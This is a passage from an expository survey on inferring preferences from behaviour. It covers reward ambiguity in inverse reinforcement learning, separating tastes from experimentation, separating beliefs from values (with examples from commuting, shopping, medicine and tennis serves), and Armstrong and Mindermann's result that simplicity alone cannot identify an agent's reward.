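
A single agent facing a known deadline can provide similar evidence. At the final step, its choice depends only on the immediate reward because no later steps remain. In the example, the real agent would then be equally likely to stay in A or move, while an agent with the equivalent reward would almost certainly move. One step earlier, the real agent would prefer to head for B, which shows that being in B for the last step is worth more than being in A. This method assumes that the reward does not change as the deadline approaches, so it would mislead an observer if, say, a worker enjoyed the job more in the last week.

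If the observer knew that the agent's reward depended only on the state and not on the action, they could rule out the equivalent table, which gives a reward of 0 for staying in A and 9 for moving. They could then work out that the reward is 1 higher for being in B than for being in A. Adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method introduced by Justin Fu and colleagues, relies on the same assumption to try to separate what it learns into a reward and a shaping term.

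Fu and colleagues tested adversarial IRL on a simulated four-legged "ant", then disabled two of its legs. Rawat and Rust report that a policy trained by a rival method, which imitates behaviour, failed completely. With the reward from adversarial IRL, the ant learned a new way to crawl. Kang shows that the guarantee behind this method also requires actions to have predictable results, states to be suitably connected, and training to converge exactly. If rewards depend on actions, as they do when a purchase costs money or a walk is tiring, the original ambiguity returns.

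### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer may not need to know the exact reward. Many questions have the same answer under every reward that fits the agent's behaviour. In the two-state example, the true and equivalent rewards make the following predictions for a softmax agent:

| Change | Chooses "move" in A: true | Equivalent | Chooses "stay" in B: true | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
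| None | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| A charge of 0.5 for each move | 65% | 65% | 84% | 84% |
| Reward for moving halved | 69% | 61% | 78% | 61% |
| Destinations swapped in A | 29% | Over 99% | 71% | Under 1% |

A fixed charge subtracts the same amount from both reward functions, so they still differ only by the shaping term and give the same predictions. Halving the reward for moving also halves part of the shaping term, so the predictions differ. Even the direction of the predicted change in B differs, because the reward for moving from B is 1 under the true function and −9 under the equivalent one, and halving it makes moving less attractive under the true function but more attractive under the equivalent one. The effect of forbidding an action could safely be predicted from either function, as long as the remaining actions still led to the same places.

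In 2021, Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues found that predictions about behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the assumptions used to identify the reward, but that important classes of prediction are not, according to Rawat and Rust.

The observer can also compare policies in the original environment. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that every reward that fits the choices gives the same difference in value between two policies that start from the same situation. Under either reward in the example, starting in A, going to B and staying there is worth 9 more than never leaving A. Using the logarithms of the choice probabilities as the reward gives the same difference, so the observer can compare policies without finding the real reward.

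The agent's choices do not show whether it would rather start in A or B, even though it usually heads for B. Starting in B is better by 1 under the true reward, but starting in A is better by 9 under the equivalent reward.

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, which describes how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved the overall quality of routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

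The ambiguity probably does little harm in this setting. Turning left leads to the same street for the traveller who supplied the data and the one who receives the recommendation. Rawat and Rust give a similar explanation for the success of a study of Shanghai taxi routes, where the road network made the result of each action predictable and the aim was to reproduce observed routes. Google Maps can therefore recommend good routes without establishing whether people take the coast road for the view along the way or for the beach at the end.

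The problem is more likely to affect a self-driving car if it has to work somewhere new. Rawat and Rust imagine a car whose reward function comes from city driving. If that reward mixes what drivers want with how city traffic responds to them, the car may drive well in town and badly on rural roads, where other traffic behaves differently.

Researchers cannot detect such a mistake from the original data, because every equivalent reward fits the data equally well. They can test their assumptions by changing the environment and seeing what people do. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin did this in 2006 with a field experiment. They estimated a model of preferences using only the control group, then used it to predict how the treatment group would respond. Rawat and Rust consider those predictions accurate and report a similar success for the model of serial fiction.

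## Reading choices made by someone still trying things out

When an agent experiments, its choice depends both on how much it expects to like an option and on how useful it would be to find out. An observer who reads every choice as a preference will confuse these two reasons.

### Alice's two commutes

Cooke gives the example of Alice, who lives in a city where Uber has just arrived. She knows how much she likes the bus. She has never taken an Uber, but thinks the bus is probably better. Tomorrow she starts a new job within walking distance, but today she still has to get to her old one, and she takes the bus. An observer who applied revealed preference would conclude that she prefers the bus to Uber.

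During the day, Alice finds out that she will be staying with her current company for a few more weeks, so she will face the same choice several more times. She takes an Uber home. The observer has now seen two contradictory choices from the same menu, although Alice's tastes have not changed and she has learned nothing new about Uber. A ride has become more useful to her because she can use what she learns from it in later choices.

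Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the bus is worth 0.6 to Alice and walking is worth 0.5. She thinks Uber is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.2, an average of 0.55. If she tries it and can choose again tomorrow, she will take another Uber if it was worth 0.9 and go back to the bus if it was worth 0.2. Tomorrow's trip will therefore be worth 0.75 on average.

| Today | Tomorrow's menu | Expected total |
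|---|---|---|
| Bus | Walk | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10 |
| Uber | Walk | 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05 |
| Bus | Bus or Uber | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 |
| Uber | Bus or Uber | 0.55 + 0.75 = 1.30 |

Ignoring this can cause a large error. Suppose all the commuters in a city have Alice's beliefs, and half of them would in fact like Uber better than the bus. None would take an Uber if this were their last commute. If they all expected to commute for weeks, all of them would take one on the first day, and half would keep doing so after that. An observer who estimated Uber's popularity from a single day could get 0, 100 or 50 per cent.

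### Identifying the tastes an agent thinks it might have

Cooke analyses choices between pairs (c, A), where c is what the agent consumes now and A is the menu it will choose from afterwards. For a definite c, the value of a pair is

W(c, A) = Σ μ(u) × [u(c) + δ × max E(u′(q) | u′(c) = u(c))]

The sum runs over every utility function u that the agent thinks might be its own, and the maximum is over the options q in the menu A. The terms have the following meanings:

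- μ(u) is the probability the agent gives to u. Alice considers two functions, which agree about the bus and walking but disagree about Uber, and gives each a probability of 0.5.
- u(c) is how good today's consumption will be if u is the right function.
- The condition u′(c) = u(c) describes what the agent learns. Consuming c tells it exactly how much it likes c, so it rules out every function that gives c a different number. An Uber ride leaves Alice with one function. A bus ride leaves her with both, because they agree about buses.
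- The maximum is the expected utility of the best option on the later menu, given the functions that remain.
- δ is the weight on the later choice. It can be greater than 1 if that choice stands for many future occasions.

If today's consumption is itself a gamble, the agent also averages over its possible outcomes.

The pairs let an observer see when an agent wants to keep its options open. If Alice takes the bus today, she will not mind committing to the bus tomorrow, perhaps by buying a monthly pass. If she takes an Uber today, she will want to stay free to take another. She may also want to keep her options open after a ride with Lyft, Uber's competitor, if she thinks that liking one service makes her more likely to like the other.

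Cooke turns these preferences into numbers using alternatives of known value. The best possible outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, so a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability β and the worst otherwise is worth β. Suppose Alice takes an Uber today and can choose tomorrow between Uber and such a gamble. The observer asks what guaranteed value she would accept in exchange for that menu.

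| Value of the alternative (β) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the menu | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If the alternative's value, β, is at most 0.2, she would take the Uber whatever she learned, so raising β adds nothing to the menu's value. Between 0.2 and 0.9, she would take the alternative only if Uber turned out to be worth 0.2, which she thinks has a probability of 0.5, so each increase in β raises the menu's value by half as much. Above 0.9, she would always take the alternative. The line plotting the menu's value against β bends at 0.2 and 0.9, the two values she thinks Uber could have, and its slope at any point is the probability she gives to Uber being worth no more than β.

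Cooke proves that choices over pairs identify the agent's possible utility functions and their probabilities in two cases. In the first, the agent's beliefs about different goods are independent. In the second, there is one option from which the agent would learn at least as much as from any other. For example, a diner might learn more from a platter of steak, chicken and lobster than from any one of those dishes.

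Outside these cases, different beliefs can produce the same choices. Suppose each of three ride services is equally likely to be good or bad for Alice. She might think they are independent, or be sure that the number of good ones is even. Either way, trying one service tells her nothing about either of the others taken separately, so her choices after one trial will be the same. The two beliefs could lead to different choices only after she had tried two services, when being sure of the even number would let her work out whether the third was good.

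The theorem also depends on Cooke's assumptions that Alice cannot form habits, want variety for its own sake, or work out by thinking whether she would like Uber. Even the fullest data of this kind would show the observer only what Alice believes about her own tastes. The observer would learn that Uber is worth either 0.9 or 0.2 to her, but not which.

### What experimentation alone shows

Observers rarely see people choose their future menus. Doctors, for example, choose which drug to prescribe but not which drugs are on the market. Cooke therefore asks what an observer could learn from experimentation alone, which requires seeing only what people choose to consume now when their future options differ.

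In Cooke's example, a doctor sees two depressed patients with identical symptoms. One will come back regularly, so the doctor can change the prescription later. The other probably won't return. If the doctor prescribes them different antidepressants, the returning patient may be getting a drug that is less likely to work at once but will reveal more about what to try next. This inference requires the patients to be alike in every other respect that matters, since a doctor might also give the second patient a different drug because nobody will be checking for side effects.

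An agent experiments with Uber against the bus if it takes the bus today whenever tomorrow's menu has only one option, whichever it is, but takes the Uber today when tomorrow's menu has both. This pattern shows that the agent thinks either could turn out to be better. We can infer less when an agent doesn't experiment, because it may be just as unsure but think that a trial isn't worthwhile.

An observer who can vary the alternative learns more. With δ at 1, Alice will experiment with Uber against any sure alternative worth between 0.55 and about 0.67. If the alternative were worth less than 0.55, she would choose Uber even if she had no later use for what she learned, so the bottom of the range is the expected utility she assigns to Uber. She stops experimenting above the range because she would give up more today than she could expect to gain later. But the range does not reveal the rest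 of her beliefs. She would experiment over the same range if she thought that Uber had a 35 per cent chance of being worth 1 and would otherwise be worth about 0.31.

People can learn some of their tastes only by choosing an option that looks worse. Cooke describes a renter who is unsure how to trade off space against money. A 500-square-foot apartment costs $900 a month, and a 900-square-foot one costs $2,500. The renter has two possible utility functions. The small apartment is worth 0.56 on both, so the renter would learn nothing by living there. The large one is worth 0.36 on one and 0.60 on the other. If the two functions are equally likely, trying the large apartment lowers expected utility by about 0.076 at first and raises it by about 0.022 in each later period, so the renter should try it only if at least four more periods will follow. An observer who saw the renter sign the $2,500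 lease might infer a strong taste for space, even though the renter expected to prefer the cheaper apartment.

### Learning only which of two things is better

Cooke's Alice learns exactly how much she likes Uber from one ride. In *Learning the Krepsian State*, Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016) assume instead that an agent learns only how it ranks the things it has already consumed, so Alice would have to try both Uber and Lyft before she knew which she preferred.

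Their starting point is a 1979 result by the economist David Kreps, who showed that a liking for flexible menus can reveal that agents are unsure of their future preferences. His method did not single out which preferences an agent had in mind. Suppose a viewer ranks menus of thrillers, comedies and documentaries purely by how many genres they contain. She might think that her ranking will be one of these:

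- thriller, comedy, documentary
- comedy, documentary, thriller
- documentary, thriller, comedy

Or she might think that it will be one of these:

- thriller, documentary, comedy
- comedy, thriller, documentary
- documentary, comedy, thriller

Both lists fit, because in each one every genre comes first once, second once and last once. Cooke avoids this ambiguity by using gambles, and Piermont and colleagues avoid it by using time. Suppose the viewer will choose a plan for three evenings once she knows her ranking. Every plan has a thriller or a comedy on the first evening, a thriller or a documentary on the second, and a comedy or a documentary on the third. The observer offers her three plans, thriller–thriller–comedy, comedy–documentary–comedy and thriller–documentary–documentary, and asks whether she would like to add thriller–thriller–documentary. If she has the first list in mind, she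 will not care, because the original plans already include an ideal one for each ranking on that list. If she has the second in mind, she will want the new plan in case she turns out to rank thrillers first, documentaries second and comedies last.

To find out how the agent expects to keep learning, the observer needs a tree of menus, in which each choice determines the next menu. In another example, an agent is unsure which of two laptops and which of two phones she prefers. She thinks that if she prefers the PC to the Mac, she will also prefer an Android phone to an iPhone, but that if she prefers the Mac, she could prefer either phone. Suppose she can choose a phone either right after trying the laptops or after trying both phones too. If she wants to wait, the observer learns that she expects to still be partly unsure about phones after trying the laptops.

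Piermont and colleagues prove that preferences over such trees identify the agent's possible rankings and how it expects to learn about them. Their method needs no gambles, but it requires the agent to rank elaborate plans that few people ever face. An observer would learn less from simpler data. Piermont and Teper (2019) show in *Plans of Action* that in a classic bandit problem, where the agent ranks strategies for choosing among uncertain actions, the observer can recover only the marginals of the agent's beliefs, which leave out how the outcomes of different actions are correlated.

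### Labelling options as tried or untried

Ferreira and Gravel use a dated list of menus and choices, which observers often have. At each date they label every option as tried or untried, and treat "untried dahl" and "tried dahl" as different items. They then test the labelled choices for contradictions.

In one example, a traveller who is new to Indian food makes the same four choices in one of two orders:

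| Meal | One order | Another order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paneer, over dahl and dosa | Paneer, over dosa |
| 2 | Dahl, over paneer | Dahl, over dosa |
| 3 | Paneer, over dosa | Paneer, over dahl and dosa |
| 4 | Dahl, over dosa | Dahl, over paneer |

Without the dates, the two records are identical, and both violate the weak axiom. In the order on the left, the traveller could be trying paneer, then dahl, and then choosing in line with what he found. Learning cannot explain the order on the right, because he has tried both dishes by the end of the second meal and still picks paneer over dahl at the third and dahl over paneer at the fourth.

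Ferreira and Gravel derive tests for five models of how an agent discovers its preferences. A myopic agent considers only the current menu, while a forward-looking one also considers which options will be available again.

| Model | How the agent regards untried options |
|---|---|
| Myopic, no prior | The model makes no assumption, so the agent may try anything at any time |
| Myopic, prior ranking | It ranks them in advance, then moves each one up or down after trying it |
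| Myopic, prior reference point | It considers them all equally good |
| Forward-looking, prior ranking | It ranks them in advance, but the ranking may depend on which will be available again |
| Forward-looking, prior reference point | It considers them equally good if they have the same future availability |

The observer tests the model with no prior by keeping only the occasions when the agent picked something it had already tried, and checking only whether its choices among tried options are consistent with one another. The other tests also use choices that involve untried options.

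Suppose the traveller picks paneer over dahl twice, then dahl over dosa, then dosa over paneer. He never has to choose between two dishes he has tried, so he passes the test with no prior, but he fails the test with a prior ranking. He ranks tried paneer above untried dahl in his second choice, untried dahl above untried dosa in his third, and untried dosa above tried paneer in his fourth, so no ranking of the dishes labelled as tried or untried fits all three choices.

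A different record passes both of those tests but fails the test that uses a prior reference point. The traveller picks paneer over dahl, dosa over paneer, dosa over dahl, and then paneer over dahl again. His choice of untried dosa over tried paneer implies that he found paneer worse than he expects an untried dish to be. His later choice of tried paneer over untried dahl implies the opposite.

The forward-looking models allow an agent to avoid a tempting dish that will be on the menu again, for fear of being unable to resist it later, but to try it on the last day. They are less useful for detecting experimentation. In the forward-looking model with a prior ranking, no record of choices could reveal experimentation. The observer would need to see the traveller reject untried dosa on its last appearance in favour of untried dahl that will return, and also see him pick untried dosa over untried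 dahl when both have the same future availability. These choices cannot both occur, because if he picks dosa before its last appearance, it is no longer untried by then, and he cannot pick it afterwards.

In the version with a prior reference point, an observer can detect experimentation only by assuming that untried dishes are otherwise equally attractive. If the traveller then picks an untried dish that will be available again over one that will not, the observer can infer that he wants to learn.

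These tests also assume that a forward-looking agent knows its future menus. If the record included Alice's earlier bus rides and a later choice between the bus and Uber, she would pass only the test with no prior. In the morning she chose the bus, which she had tried, over an untried Uber that would be available again, and in the evening she chose the Uber. The contradiction would disappear from the forward-looking tests if the observer knew that in the morning she did not expect to face the choice again, but the record does not include her expectations.

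The tests treat one trial as enough to settle a preference. Ferreira and Gravel suggest that a researcher could instead look for the smallest number of trials that would explain a record of choices. But any record will pass the tests if the researcher allows enough trials.

### Estimating tastes from purchases

Marketing researchers and economists have tried to separate tastes from learning in supermarket and medical records. Most build on a 1996 model by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane, and Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) organise their survey of the field, *Learning Models*, around it. In this model, a shopper starts with an estimate of each brand's quality and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Each use of a brand gives a noisy signal of its true quality, and the shopper averages the estimate and the signal, giving more weight to whichever has the lower variance. If the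 estimate is 5 with a variance of 4, a signal of 9 with the same variance raises the estimate to 7 and halves its variance to 2.

A shopper tries an unfamiliar brand if the gain from trial, the value of making better choices later, exceeds the expected utility given up today. A trial can be useful even if the new brand proves worse, because the shopper then knows how large a discount would make it worth buying. Risk aversion discourages trying new brands, because it lowers the expected utility of a brand whose quality is uncertain. Ching and colleagues point out that researchers cannot use raw purchase patterns to measure the gain from trial or risk aversion without a model of how the two combine.

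To separate tastes from prior beliefs, the researcher compares shoppers who have different amounts of information. Someone who knows every brand well has nothing to gain from a trial, so that shopper's choices reveal only tastes and sensitivity to price. The researcher estimates prior beliefs, patience and risk aversion from how less experienced shoppers behave differently. Erdem and Keane assumed that a brand's true quality was the same for everyone, and that shoppers' opinions differed because some had better luck with it than others. Their model fitted the purchases better than a popular formula that gave more weight to recent purchases.

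It is harder to know what shoppers had learned before the data began. People who like a brand will already have bought it many times, and a researcher who ignores this will usually overestimate how much past purchases influence later ones. Erdem and Keane had three years of data and used the first two only to estimate what each household knew at the start of the third.

*Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand* (Crawford and Shum, 2005) dealt with this problem by studying patients who seemed to be starting treatment. Crawford and Shum analysed 98,634 prescriptions for anti-ulcer drugs, written for 34,972 patients in the Rome area, and left out anyone who had received one in the first months of the data. Each drug could vary from patient to patient in how well it relieved symptoms and how well it cured the illness. Among patients who received eight prescriptions, 10 per cent switched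 drugs at the second prescription, 8.8 per cent at the third and 3.1 per cent at the fourth, before switching became more common again. Crawford and Shum thought this suggested that patients experimented early and later switched away from drugs that had not worked, but they needed a model to separate the two kinds of switching.

They estimated that a single prescription resolved more than two-thirds of a patient's initial uncertainty. However, 54 per cent of the patients received only one prescription. First prescriptions, which made up more than a third of the total, reflect what doctors expected before the patient had tried anything.

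Crawford and Shum determined these expectations by assuming that doctors' beliefs about a new patient matched the actual spread of results among patients of the same type. They relaxed the assumption for omeprazole, which had only just entered the market, and let doctors' beliefs about it change every six months until the final half-year. If doctors underrated an older drug, the model could explain its low use only by something else, such as poor results, unless the few patients who tried it did well enough to contradict that.

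Differences in taste can also look like learning. Suppose that half of all shoppers prefer brand A and buy it 90 per cent of the time, while the other half prefer brand B and buy A 10 per cent of the time. They all know their tastes already, so none of them is learning. Overall, A has a 50 per cent share. But of the shoppers who bought A last time, 82 per cent will buy it again, rising to 89 per cent after two purchases of A in a row and 90 per cent after three. The figures rise because a longer run of A purchases makes it more likely that the shopper preferred A all along. They would also rise quickly and then level off if shoppers were trying A and growing more confident in it.

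Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012), in *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, combined purchase records with a survey of the same shoppers' brand preferences. They concluded that without the survey, estimates of learning about packaged goods are "vastly overstated". Horsky, Misra and Nelson (2006), in *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models*, also used survey and purchase data, and concluded that standard models underestimate how much brand preferences matter and overestimate loyalty. An observer who ignores learning will mistake a shopper's experiments for tastes, but one who looks for learning without measuring tastes may find learning that never happened.

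Discarding a person's early choices would not remove all the exploratory ones. In the music experiment by Lévy-Garboua and colleagues, people explored more at first when the styles were unfamiliar, but they were still exploring at the end even when they knew all the styles. Ching and colleagues recommend collecting direct measures of what people experience and expect.

The distinction also matters for measuring how much people benefit from a product. Economists usually estimate this from demand, the amounts people would buy at different prices. Ching and colleagues warn that when people are still learning, demand depends on what they know as well as what they like. An advertisement could raise demand without making the product better for anyone.

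### Never tried or disliked

All of these methods learn about an agent's taste for an option from what the agent does after trying it. Consider three commuters who take the bus every day:

| | Belief about Uber | True value of Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.9 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.2 |
| Clara | 0.9 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.9 |
| Dan | Certain that it is 0.2 | 0.2 |

The bus is worth 0.6 to each of Dan, Ben and Clara. Dan tried Uber before the observer's record began, and disliked it. Ben and Clara have never tried it, and they care so little about the future that trying it does not seem worthwhile. All three records show them taking the bus every day, and would still show this after fifty years.

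An observer could tell Dan apart from the others by offering a discount worth 0.1 on one Uber ride. Ben and Clara would accept, since the discount would raise the expected value of the ride to 0.65, while Dan would refuse. But the observer could not tell Ben from Clara until they took the ride, because the true value of Uber can affect their behaviour only through what they learn from riding in one. Until then, every choice they make is equally likely whether Uber is worth 0.2 or 0.9 to them, so by Bayes' rule the observer's opinion does not change. If Clara were wrongly certain that Uber was worth 0.2, the observer could not tell her apart from Dan either.

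Models with a softmax rule can hide this problem because they give every option some chance of being chosen every time. With β at 20 and estimates of 0.6 for the bus and 0.2 for Uber, a commuter would take an Uber about once in 3,000 trips, or once in six years of commuting twice a day. Given unlimited data, the observer would eventually see what happened after such a ride. But the ride is only certain to happen under the formula, and a real commuter may never take it.

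The observer also can't assume that people will eventually try everything. Delaney and colleagues complain that earlier theories of preference discovery, including those of Cooke and of Piermont and colleagues, either make learning so easy that agents learn everything or don't focus on whether agents learn everything. Kapera (2024), in *Learning, experimentation and the convergence of the discovered preferences*, concludes that the preferences a consumer discovers through experimentation never fully converge to the real ones.

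The observer can learn something from other people's experiences. If half of the commuters who try Uber like it, the observer might guess that Clara has an even chance of liking it too. But those who chose to try it may not be typical, and if tastes vary, the average is a poor guide to any one person's. Osborne (2007), in *Consumer Learning, Switching Costs, and Heterogeneity*, estimated that buyers of laundry detergent had very similar expectations of new products before trying them, but that the tastes they discovered afterward were less alike.

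An observer can tell Ben from Clara only if something gets them to try an Uber. Shops sometimes cause such trials by accident. Zeyveld studied a supermarket chain that offers customers a substitute when an item in a curbside pickup order is out of stock, and compared each household's purchases before and after. Customers can refuse the substitute, so those who accept it may already have expected to like it.

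Researchers can also arrange trials themselves. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2018), in *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, ran blind taste tests in shops, comparing a retailer's own-brand foods with the leading national brands. Shoppers predicted that they would be fairly unlikely to pick the own-brand product, but an overwhelming majority did. The own-brand products gained market share the following week, which suggests that at least some shoppers had been avoiding a product they would have liked. The blind choices alone do not prove that buying the national brand was a mistake, because some shoppers may value the brand name for its own sake.

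## Separating values from beliefs and mistakes

A man takes an umbrella to work on a dry morning. He may hate getting wet, or he may think rain is likely. Suppose that carrying the umbrella lowers his utility by 1 unit and getting wet would lower it by w. If he thinks the chance of rain is p, he should take the umbrella whenever p × w is greater than 1.

Suppose one man thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain and would lose 4 by getting wet, while another thinks there is a 10 per cent chance and would lose 20. Both expect to lose 2 if they leave the umbrella at home, so they make the same choice, and a softmax rule gives them the same probability of making it. Watching them on more mornings like this one will therefore not help an observer tell them apart. But if both hear and believe a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain, the first man expects to lose only 0.4 and leaves the umbrella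 behind, while the second still expects to lose 2 and takes it.

### Asking people what they expect

Economists often deal with this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If it rains on half of the mornings that look like this one, the observer sets p at 0.5 and infers that getting wet would lower the man's utility by at least 2. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. A pessimist who thought rain was 90 per cent likely would take the umbrella even if getting wet would lower his utility by only 1.2, and the observer would overestimate how much he dislikes getting wet.

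The econometrician Charles Manski argued in 2004 that economists should measure expectations instead of assuming them. Observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so a researcher who assumes the expectations has partly assumed the preferences. A teenager who leaves school early may dislike studying, or may underestimate how much more graduates earn. Manski proposed asking people for probabilities, such as the percentage chance that they would earn more than a certain amount with a degree. The researcher can then use the answers in place of p, or check whether it was reasonable to assume rational expectations.

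Survey answers are imperfect measures of belief. Many people round to the nearest 5 or 10 per cent, and some say "50 per cent" when they have no idea. The method also assumes that people act on the probabilities they report.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

Once an observer knows the probabilities, uncertain decisions can reveal more about an agent's values than clear-cut ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c and no treatment has an expected loss of q × (1 − c), so the doctor should treat when q is at least c.

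If she treats patients with a 25 per cent chance of a heart attack but not those with a 15 per cent chance, c is between 0.15 and 0.25. For her, missing a heart attack is between 3 and 5.7 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. If she had a perfect test for heart attacks, she would treat exactly the patients who were having one, whatever the value of c, so we could not infer from her decisions how she weighs the two mistakes.

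Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to 1/(d × ε), where ε is the error the observer will accept in c and d measures how often cases fall near the doctor's threshold. Doubling the number of decisions therefore halves the error. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the observer needs ten times as many decisions.

The observer can recover c even if the doctor only uses the best rule from a limited set, such as rules that ignore some of the patient's records, as long as the observer knows the set. Under a further technical condition, the observer can recover c without knowing which of several sets she uses.

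However, the proof assumes that the doctor and the observer both know the true relationship between symptoms and heart attacks. Suppose the doctor treats patients whose true risk is 20 per cent or more because she wrongly thinks their risk is at least 40 per cent. Her real c is 0.4, which means she considers a missed heart attack 1.5 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. An observer who used the true risks would put c at 0.2 and conclude that she considers it 4 times as bad.

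### Inferring beliefs from tennis serves

An observer who knows what an agent wants can use its choices to infer its beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) did this with professional tennis players. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a service game (the run of points in which one player serves) and 0 for losing it. They then used play-by-play records from the Match Charting Project, an online database, to study whether players served to the receiver's left, right or body.

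Players vary their serves among these directions. If they do so unpredictably in equilibrium, each direction must give the server the same chance of winning, because otherwise he could gain by choosing the better one on that serve. Anderson and colleagues tested this for ten pairings of top players, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, and found that the chance of winning the point differed between directions in nine of them.

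They therefore estimated how often each kind of serve actually landed in and won the point, and then which beliefs about those probabilities would best explain the choices of a server who was trying to win. The server plans for the whole game in one version of the model, only to the end of the point in another, and only for the current serve in a third.

The model in which servers plan for the whole game usually required them to be too pessimistic about their chances. For Nadal serving to Federer, it implied that he expected to win 64 per cent of his service games, when he actually won 79 per cent. Planning to the end of the point fitted best for four pairings, planning for the current serve for three, and planning for the whole game for one. For the other two pairings, a flexible description of the serves that assumed nothing about planning fitted better than all three models.

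The players seem to lose little by being short-sighted. If Nadal used the true probabilities when serving to Djokovic, he would win 92 per cent of his service games instead of 71 per cent, even if he planned only one point at a time. Planning for the whole game would add almost nothing. Anderson and colleagues conclude that players lose games mainly because they have false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than because they fail to maximise.

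A gain of 20 percentage points for one of the best players in history is hard to believe, and the calculation assumes that Djokovic would not adapt. Anderson and colleagues expect that he eventually would, and say that only a field experiment could settle how much servers would gain. Their rejection of equal chances of winning the point also depends on accounting for where a player hit his earlier serves. Without that, they could reject equal chances for only two of the ten pairings, and several earlier studies found no difference between serve directions. The estimated beliefs come from results as well as choices, because a single set of probabilities has to fit both.

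### The same records, with no mistakes allowed

*Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses records from the same project but makes the opposite assumption, that players maximise perfectly and may care about more than winning.

Dupuy studies how much risk players take with their serves. A risky serve is more likely to win the point outright and more likely to miss. A safer serve leads to more rallies. The model gives a value of 1 to a point won with an unreturned serve and β to a point won in a longer rally (this β is unrelated to the one in the softmax rule). The player then maximises

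(chance of winning the point) + (β − 1) × (chance of winning it in a rally)

Suppose a risky serve wins 61 per cent of points (30 per cent in rallies and 31 per cent quickly), while a safe serve wins 60 per cent (35 per cent in rallies and 25 per cent quickly). A player who cares only about winning should choose the risky serve. A player who values a rally win more than 1.2 times as much as a quick win should choose the safe serve, because the extra 5 percentage points of rally wins are then worth more than the 6 percentage points of quick wins it loses.

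Dupuy estimated a β above 1 for 119 of the 151 players he studied, and for 76 of them it was statistically significantly above 1. Without this preference, players would win 0.4 percentage points more of their service points. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000, or 13.5 per cent.

Dupuy infers that tennis players give up some success for the pleasure of a rally. The paper cites players who talk about enjoying themselves on court. It also cites training habits: top players spend about 90 per cent of their training time on baseline rallies, even though servers win about 45 per cent of their points with unreturned serves. But a player who only wanted to win might train the same way if rallies were harder to master than serves.

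False beliefs could explain the same caution. A player who wrongly thought the risky serve won only 59 per cent of points would choose the safe one even without enjoying rallies. In 2009 Franc Klaassen and Jan Magnus also found that servers departed from the best trade-off between power and accuracy, and treated this as inefficiency. The serve records alone cannot separate the two explanations, because Dupuy's assumption rules out mistakes and Anderson and colleagues' assumption rules out a taste for rallies. Asking players to estimate how often each serve would win, as Manski proposed, would help.

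### Every reward fits some way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about this problem. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An explanation of the agent's behaviour is a pair (p, R) that produces its observed policy.

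Imagine someone who always chooses cake over salad. Three of the pairs that fit are:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent to reward: picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

A machine meant to please this person should order cake under the first explanation, salad under the second, and either one under the third.

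For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the policy. An observer who allows every possible planner therefore learns nothing about the reward function from the agent's behaviour, even if they can predict that behaviour perfectly.

A machine that acts on such an observer's guess could do very badly. Regret is the gap between the value a policy achieves and the best achievable value. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

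Observing a rational agent in a different environment often resolves the ambiguity about its reward, but it does not resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then −p applied to −R gives the same result as p applied to R on every menu and in every environment, because the two minus signs cancel.

Asking the cake eater does not solve the problem either. Saying "I like cake" is also behavior, and an anti-rational agent who hated cake would say it too. Manski avoids this problem in his surveys only by assuming that people answer honestly.

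### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Most people would dismiss the anti-rational cake eater as absurd. One way to justify this is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Computer scientists often measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation by this measure still does not select the pair that an observer wants.

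Their argument starts from the fact that any planner and reward that fit the policy can generate it, by applying the planner to the reward. A program for such a pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with only a little extra code. It also takes only a little code to turn the policy into a strange pair, such as a planner that always follows the policy together with a reward of zero. The programs for these strange pairs are therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Reversing both parts of the intended pair takes only a few more symbols, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

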